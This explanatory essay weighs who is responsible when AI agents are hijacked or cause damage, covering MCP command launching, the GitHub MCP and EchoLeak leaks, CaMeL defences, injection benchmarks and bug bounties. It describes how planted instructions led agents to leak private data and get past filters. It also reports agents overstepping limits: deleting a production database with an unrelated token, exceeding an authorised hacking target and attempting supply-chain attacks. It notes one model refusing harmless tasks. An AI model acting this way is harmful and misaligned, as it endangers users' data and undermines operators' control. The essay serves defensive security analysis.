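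OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the kits. It suggested either letting developers define a fixed list of commands for users to choose from or requiring them to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands may run. OX reports that Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and regarded checking the input as the developer's job. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security tool, gives a longer reply from Anthropic, which says that the design "does represent a secure default". But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment and that "expected" was the only word the company had explicitly stated on the record, so the fuller account of Anthropic's reasons comes from its critics.

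The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy is closer to a first-hand statement. It states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that whoever runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. That passage is about attacks between a client and a server, so it does not directly address who should check the source of a launch command.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's position. A launcher exists to run programs, whereas a calculator never needed to run arbitrary code. Most programming languages have a similar function, which cannot distinguish a command from the developer's own files from one that a stranger typed. All ten products in OX's table of CVE entries are applications or frameworks built by other developers, who chose how commands could enter them.

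OX's best counterexample is Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX got past the filter in one step by using a permitted program's option to run other commands. This suggests that if thousands of developers write their own filters, many of the filters will be bad, whereas a change to the kits would reach all of those developers. That would make the kits' maintainers the cheapest cost avoider. Flowise's failure also counts against part of OX's own proposal, because a list of permitted program names inside the kits could fail in the same way. A list of complete commands, with every option fixed in advance, would hold up better. The flag would block nothing by itself, but it would take one line of code and make the danger hard to overlook, and Anthropic has published no explanation of why it would be a bad idea.

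LangChain was also part of this dispute, because its MCP adapter passes launch commands to the kits unchanged. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain replied that checking untrusted input is "the responsibility of the application author". That position is easier to defend here than it would have been for the maths component, where LangChain's own code sent the model's output to `exec` without giving the application's author a choice.

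In most of OX's cases, a person could supply the command directly, so no model had to write it. But in Windsurf, a coding assistant, the model could edit the settings file that lists launch commands, so instructions planted on a website could make it add a command, which then ran without the user's approval. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* addresses a related case, one-click installation. It would require the program to show the user the exact command, with all its arguments, and get consent before running it. Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two other coding programs, already show a consent dialog for such installations. A similar dialog in Windsurf would have given the user a chance to stop the planted command.

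## Leaks through GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the Windsurf case, planted text reached the plainly dangerous function of launching commands. In 2025, security researchers showed that it can also do harm through everyday functions such as reading a file or displaying an image. They made agents leak private data through GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft took responsibility for the Copilot flaw and fixed it, but no single company could do the same for the GitHub leak. Both cases were examples of the confused deputy problem, which programmers had encountered decades before language models.

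### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. He had worked with the systems of Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could save those statistics.

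That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered the file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy asked who was to blame and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It also could not refuse names in its own directory, because someone with legitimate access might want the output there. A check for the billing file alone would have missed every other sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct when its author finished it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. On that account, the mistake was made by whoever gave the program more access, which is the integrator's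 role.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, which it could not keep apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

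An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's permissions is in the compiler's position, but it is easier to misuse because the text can change its whole task. Tymshare's customer could change only where the compiler's output went. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents too. They would help agents less than they helped the compiler, whose code fixed in advance which capability went with which output. An agent that can read private files and post in public chooses what to post based on the text in front of it, so capabilities prevent a leak only if someone withholds one of those two powers.

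### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets agents read and change repositories. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server is an open-source tool separate from the GitHub platform and that it works on the user's account, so an agent using it can reach the user's private data.

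Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described how this access could cause a leak. The company, which sells security software for agents, set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. It planted instructions in an issue in the game's repository, then asked Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, gathered information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

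The account's owner was entitled to make each of these API calls. The harm came from the sequence, in which a stranger's text led the model to read a private file and put its contents on a public page. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

In a real attack, the stranger who planted the issue would bear most of the moral blame but may be impossible to find, so the practical dispute is over who else is responsible.

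The user could have given the agent less access. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir pointed out that GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository. With a token for only the game's repository, the agent would have had nothing private to leak. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, although Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Skipping these precautions is a real omission, but the user had only asked the agent to read some public bug reports, and few people would expect that to expose their salary.

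Anthropic was both the model's developer and the integrator. As the developer, it had trained a model that followed a stranger's instructions, which Invariant Labs considered relatively simple. Invariant Labs published no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the leak was possible but not how often an attacker would succeed. As the integrator, Anthropic supplied a program that handled every call in the session and could have checked for dangerous combinations of calls.

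Invariant Labs published a rule of this kind, which blocks a call to a different repository from one used earlier in the same session. The rule would have stopped the agent when it tried to move from the game to the private projects. It would also block a user who needs two repositories for one task, and it would miss a leak by email because it covers only actions on repositories.

GitHub bears more responsibility than Invariant Labs and DevClass suggest. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise reported "no obvious fix". An API provider can usually reply that it doesn't know which other tools an agent has, but here a single server supplied all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The server also received every call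 that Invariant Labs' rule examines, so GitHub could have offered the same rule as a setting. It could not have imposed the rule on everyone, because it had no way to tell whether a user wanted an agent to combine two repositories.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can read the emails and files that its user can read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from published accounts. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot would retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it would put confidential information into its answer in a form that the employee's own program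 sent to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. Aim Labs also reported that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of permitted websites to restrict where images could come from. Aim Labs got past all of them. The classifier was probabilistic, but the filter and the list were ordinary code, so an attacker who found a gap in either could rely on it working every time.

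Nobody disputed that the Copilot flaw was Microsoft's. The CVE record reproduced in GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft assigned the number itself and listed its own product as affected. The record tags Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning that it runs only on the vendor's systems. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

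Microsoft could accept responsibility for the flaw more easily than anyone in the GitHub case could have. It ran the email service, the file storage, the assistant and the program that displayed the answers, so it could inspect and change every step. Customers also had some control because, according to Aim Labs, an organisation could set Copilot to ignore outside emails. But Microsoft had chosen a default setting that exposed them.

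In June 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record of another flaw through which an outsider could obtain information by command injection. It is unclear from the short description whether the attack resembled EchoLeak, but four months of work on that earlier flaw had evidently not removed every way for injected commands to expose data.

OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications uses the term "excessive agency" for systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. Reddy and Gujral apply it to the step in which Copilot brought a stranger's email into an internal query, which they treat as a breach of least privilege. The term fits the GitHub demonstration better, because the agent needed to read the issues on one public repository but could open every private one and publish what it found. Copilot needed to read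 its user's email to do its job, and it could still leak data even though it could not send messages on its own. A product may therefore remain unsafe when it reads strangers' text, even after the integrator removes every unnecessary power.

### Thacker and the NCSC on the root cause

In November 2025, the bug hunter Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that an injection is usually just the means of delivering an attack. He estimates from experience that in around 95 per cent of cases, the vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do with the resulting output.

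His example is an assistant that reads its user's email. A stranger's message could make the assistant send out the user's data in three ways. The injected text is nearly the same in all three, but each needs a different fix.

| How the data leaves | Thacker's repair | Where the repair falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant displays an image whose web address contains the data | Load images only from a few trusted sites, or after the user approves | In EchoLeak, a permitted Microsoft service passed the data on |
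| The assistant emails the data to the stranger | Ask the user before sending anything | Users may approve without reading |
| The assistant requests a web page whose address contains the data | Allow no requests, ask first, or allow only addresses that the user supplied | The assistant becomes less useful for research |

Thacker also recommends telling the model to ignore instructions in outside material, but he expects attackers to get around that.

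Thacker's argument is persuasive as a way to assign repair work. An engineer who receives a report titled "prompt injection" may spend weeks adjusting a prompt, while one who receives "unauthorised email sending" knows to add an approval step. The argument is weaker as an account of causes. Thacker calls the application's design the root cause partly because someone can fix it, whereas the injection "may be unavoidable", but an unavoidable problem can still be a cause. If developers later found a reliable way to prevent injection, his test would move the root cause of an identical leak from the application to the model, even though the leak happened in the same way.

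Thacker makes an exception for applications where the model's judgement is the product. If a company uses a model to read security logs and raise alerts, an intruder who gets instructions into the logs could make the model ignore the intrusion. Permission checks would not help, because the harm is a missing alert, and having a person review every log would make the model pointless. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is the vulnerability here, and that the company can only improve its prompts, filters and training and live with the remaining risk. The false "no jobs" answer in the tests by Pedro and colleagues was the same kind of failure. The exception may grow well past 5 per cent if more firms let models screen job applicants or decide insurance claims.

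In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It does not mention Thacker, but it addresses the same question and gives a different diagnosis. David C explains that a database can keep commands and data apart, while a language model receives both as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers use training and filtering to try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore expects that they may never fully solve prompt injection, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix his compiler, but David C thinks the designers of an agent can only make attacks rarer and less harmful.

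David C advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and limiting those tools with ordinary code. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be wrong to use a language model for the job, whereas Thacker advises accepting the risk in his hard cases.

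David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent in the GitHub demonstration would have had only the stranger's privileges after reading the stranger's issue, so it could not have opened the private repositories. But if it had read the private files earlier in the session, it could still have published them, because strangers can open pull requests too. An integrator that adopts the rule therefore also has to start a fresh session before the agent reads outside text, or block the agent from posting publicly afterwards.

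Thacker and David C would both put firm limits around the model rather than rely on its good behaviour. Thacker thinks that an integrator who does this has, in most cases, fixed the bug, but David C thinks the defect remains in the model and that the people who build and run the system have to manage it for as long as they use it.

This difference matters most for model developers, who have little to answer for outside Thacker's hard cases on his account, but who supply a component with a lasting weakness on David C's. It is hard to fault a company for not removing a weakness that nobody can remove, but its customers can fairly expect it to warn them and to reduce the weakness where it can. The concert-ticket tests by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian showed that models differ in how easily they are confused, so an inherently confusable model can still be much harder to confuse than its competitors.

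### What bug-bounty programmes pay for

Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and the rules of these bug-bounty programmes have to classify prompt injection. A company may fix a flaw that earns no reward, but the rules still show which problems it treats as its responsibility.

Microsoft's severity scale for flaws in AI systems, introduced in August 2023, rates an injection by its effect (Microsoft, 2023). An injection is "critical" if it steals another user's data, or acts on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. It is "important" if the victim has to click something. If it only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue, not a security flaw. EchoLeak needed no click, so it belonged in the critical class.

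Microsoft applied the same thinking to a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty that ran for a month in February and March 2026. It offered up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection, and up to $30,000 for code injection. A submission earned the highest award it qualified for, so researchers had good reason to show what an injection could lead to. The rules gave no reward for injections that affect only the attacker, which is sensible because they harm nobody else.

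Those rules also excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design", which treats a customer who builds an agent with Microsoft's tools as the integrator. The exclusion is fair if the customer chose the agent's permissions, but much less fair if they accepted the defaults.

For its consumer Copilot, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in the OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. A researcher whose injection succeeds therefore has to decide whether the flaw is in the model or in the product around it, a question on which Thacker and David C disagree. Microsoft's wider bounty programme, however, was expanding to cover third-party code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*.

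Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

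Google took a narrower view of Antigravity, its coding tool. Willison noted that Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection of the tool's browser agent as "known issues", which earned no reward although Google was working on them. A researcher whose account appears in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reported an injection that triggered tool calls. Google replied that this was expected or already known, but the known issue it linked to was a different problem, leaks through images. Thacker complains that companies do this, treating separate bugs as duplicates because each report contains the words "prompt injection".

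Yet Google paid for an Antigravity flaw that Pillar Security reported in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that injected instructions could run an attacker's code even in Secure Mode, and that Google patched the flaw in February. These few cases suggest that Google accepted a flaw when an injection defeated a protection it had promised, and otherwise treated injection as a limitation of the product. Meanwhile, Antigravity's users carried the risk, and Willison advised them to give coding agents only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits.

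OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty avoids the argument over the word "vulnerability" by accepting reports that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including cases in which OpenAI finds that an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent". *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a blog post by the consultancy Gend, reports that an attack has to be reproducible at least half the time. Such a threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who emails 1,000 people with agents and succeeds with one in twenty still has 50 victims.

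## Experiments that compare safer models with safer systems

A company can have a duty to prevent a harm only if it is able to. Thacker and David C disagree about whether the root cause of prompt injection is the application or the model, but experiments can measure how much protection each layer provides. Researchers have given different models control of the same tools, and have run the same models inside different programs.

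### AgentDojo

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments: an office suite, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Agents have a total of 74 tools that read or change simulated data in these environments. The researchers wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a text file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

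In each test, Debenedetti and colleagues plant an attacker's instructions in something the agent will read while it does an ordinary task. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. The researchers use conventional code to check the simulated data for what the agent did, rather than a language model, because the planted text might fool that model too.

AgentDojo has three measures:

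- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

An agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on the last measure and be useless, so the first two matter as much.

A planted message that addressed GPT-4o and its user by name succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases. The researchers' strongest attack on the same model succeeded in 7.5 per cent of cases when the program applied the principle of least privilege to each task. The model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside material, and the program withdrew the rest, so an agent asked to summarise emails had no tool for sending them.

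Restricting an agent's tools in advance fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something, or when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17 per cent of the cases. For example, an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, and an attacker can steal money with that tool alone.

### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It controls both which tools an agent has and what the agent does with them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL extends a design he proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads.

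Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees this request but never the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
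document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

A separate reading model answers the two questions. It sees the notes but has no tools, so it can only return a name and an address. The planning model doesn't see those answers either.

If a stranger adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every file to him, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step and the reading model cannot send anything. Rewording the line would not help him, since the planning model never reads it. But if he replaced Bob's address with his own, the program would run as planned and send him the document. Willison's original design was vulnerable to this attack.

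CaMeL closes this gap by labeling each value, as the program runs, with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so its label marks it as untrusted. Before `send_email` runs, CaMeL checks a rule, for example that documents may go only to addresses the user already trusts. Under that rule, CaMeL lets the email go to Bob if the user already trusts his address, but it blocks an email to the stranger or asks the user to approve it.

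CaMeL fixes in advance which value goes to which tool, giving an agent the property that made Hardy's capabilities suit a compiler. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes this kind of guarantee as the main advantage such systems have over detectors and extra training, which only make a successful attack less likely.

### The cost in completed tasks

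The guarantee makes agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw, the defence that the paper introduces, it completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. However, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

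CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL.

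Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the exact output format to each tool's description. API providers could publish those formats once for everyone, which would make it easier for integrators to build safer agents.

### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL cannot stop false information from reaching the user. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes an assistant always recommend that hotel. Separating the planner from the data doesn't help, because the assistant is supposed to use the listing. The false "no jobs" answer in the tests by Pedro and colleagues was a similar failure. Outside text can also influence which of several planned steps the program takes, but it cannot add new steps.

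The rules are another weak point because somebody has to write and maintain them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on specifications written in advance, and raises the question of where these come from. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules. Overly strict rules also produce more approval requests, which users tend to accept without reading. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules, so their results show the effect of separating the plan from the data, but not whether CaMeL with rules would stop the switched address.

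Requests such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" give the planner almost nothing to plan from, and they are the easiest to attack. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two groups of more specific requests. Users therefore affect the risk by how much they leave open, but agents are appealing because users don't have to spell everything out.

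CaMeL also relies on the plan being correct. If the planning model misinterprets "clean up the old test files" and writes a program that deletes the clients' tax records, no attacker is involved and the data labels show nothing suspicious. Only a rule restricting deletions or a way to undo them would save the files.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. One agent fetched the records and another coordinated the work, and neither agent's planning model saw the planted text. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and emailed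 the data to the outside address.

Each agent worked as designed, so its maker could fairly have called it secure. The mistake was in the connection between them, which the integrator builds. More generally, Chu points out that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack routed through another.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query in that one agent sends another the instruction and the data separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each model.

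| Attacks that succeeded (per cent) | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first column shows that the attack success rate varies from more than a third to zero depending on the model. The columns to its right show that a change in the system lowers the rate to zero even for GPT-4.1. An integrator could therefore have protected its users from these attacks even while using a model that follows strangers' instructions fairly often.

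The low figures without CaMeL need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8 per cent of ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails at its user's tasks will often fail at an attacker's too. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5's figure of zero is more impressive. But researchers who let attackers adapt have found that defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against new ones. They include Ma and colleagues and the US government's testers in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

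### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

Model developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some of these now include success rates for prompt injection.

A single prompt-injection attempt against GPT-5.6 usually fails. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, such attempts succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against Sol, the most capable version, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of all three versions, planted instructions succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

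Attackers can often try more than once. The next table gives the share of cases in which they succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Most of the figures are from Schneier on Security, and the one for Opus 4.8 is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
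| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

A single attempt on Sol succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time, while an attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds 20 per cent of the time, more than six times as often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38 per cent. It is probably lower because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so an attacker who keeps failing is probably facing one of the hard ones.

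Luna was the most resistant version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's test and the least resistant in Gray Swan's. The two tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently, but a customer who saw only one could easily choose the wrong version. Many customers have even less information. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, some with repeated attempts, while OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use and Google had published none for Gemini 3. An integrator is harder to blame for picking a vulnerable model when the developer hasn't published the figures the integrator would need.

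The system a model is connected to can matter more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent.

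Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to Schneier on Security, nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison is less impressed by this progress, because an attacker will look for the one attack in a hundred that works. His standard is right for a secret that someone will try repeatedly to steal, but too strict for small or reversible harms, where stopping 99 attacks out of 100 prevents most of the loss.

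### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody is trying to trick them. There is much less evidence about this, and the studies measure several different things.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how well agents recover from mistakes in *More Vulnerable than You Think*. They took records of agents using tools, cut each one short, added a faulty call and let the agent continue. Most agents coped fairly well after calling the wrong tool. They did worse after calling the right tool with a wrong value, because they tended to trust whatever the tool returned. After a wrong value, GPT-4o's completion rate fell only from 74.2 to 71.8 per cent, but the rate for InternLM2.5 7B, a small open model, fell from 69.3 to 46.0 per cent.

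Larger models were not reliably better at this. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 recovered well from missing arguments but lost 13 points after a wrong value, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter version. An API can reject a call with a missing argument, but it would normally accept a valid call that names the wrong folder. The study has limited bearing on liability because it used models from 2024 or earlier and counted unfinished tasks rather than harm.

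Tests of hacking skill come closer to measuring harm. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was allowed to attack 48 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0 per cent.

Other evidence about Astra is less favourable. According to Socket, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people depend on. The attacks were simulated, so they do not show how often the product customers use would attempt them.

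A model can therefore stay within its limits in one test and still behave dangerously in another. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

CaMeL's separation of plan and data would do little against this behaviour, because the unsafe step could come from the planning model itself. Isolation could still contain the behaviour if it works, but models have breached real companies during tests in which isolation failed. In addition to training, OpenAI's internal precautions include stricter isolation and monitoring of all the model's activity, according to its safety overview for Astra.

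### The missing comparison with people

These experiments support the claim that models make unsafe requests easier to produce. In AgentDojo, an attacker only needs to write ordinary sentences where an agent will read them. The large differences between models also show that developers can make such attacks harder.

AgentDojo and the study by Xiong and colleagues don't show whether agents produce unsafe requests more often than people, because neither includes human operators. A proper comparison would give office workers and agents the same inboxes, tools, permissions and planted messages, then count the harmful actions of each. The office workers would take some harmful actions too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

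Such a study would also have to record how many actions each side took and how much damage each mistake caused, because the expected loss depends on both.

A comparison with humans matters less for OpenAI's finding about Sol, because professional security testers probably would not go beyond their authorised target 48 per cent of the time. People do delete the wrong folder, however, and without a human error rate nobody can tell how much of that risk the model has added.

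## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

In April 2026, two customers of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, lost live data eleven days apart through the same API call. According to the customers, a person made the first call and an AI agent made the second. The cases show how one API handled the same call from a person and from an agent, though two cases are too few to compare their error rates. The second customer was PocketOS, and its founder and Railway both published detailed accounts of the incident.

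### The call and the recovery

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, appeared the next day. The company was using Cursor, a coding assistant, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

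The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. There it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a Railway database keeps its files. It needed a token to do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Then it used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway this instruction:

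`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production database, the live data the rental firms relied on. Railway's API deleted it without requiring confirmation, and the backups also disappeared from view. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane consulted lawyers, though any compensation for PocketOS or its customers would depend largely on their contracts.

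Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days and describes a 30-hour outage. Crane instead gives 30 hours as the time he had waited without learning whether Railway could recover anything. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup.

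Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, and he quoted its documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway blog post, explains that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard where customers manage their services, but that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer. The recovery supports Railway's version. However, PocketOS could neither see those copies nor restore them itself, so they saved the data but did not prevent Saturday's disruption.

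The two accounts also conflict over the token. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned of its wider powers, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab does not dispute the purpose, but he lists four levels of access:

- account tokens, which cover everything in a customer's account
- workspace tokens, which cover one team's workspace
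- project tokens, which cover one project, or a single environment within it
- OAuth permissions, which a user grants in detail to an outside application

PocketOS had an account token, but Railway did offer a way to limit a token to one project or environment, contrary to Crane's claim. He was closer to the truth about operations, because the first three levels, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A live service's domains belong to its production environment, so even a project token for managing them could probably have deleted the production volume.

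### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent's admission, "on the record, in writing", and many headlines repeated it.

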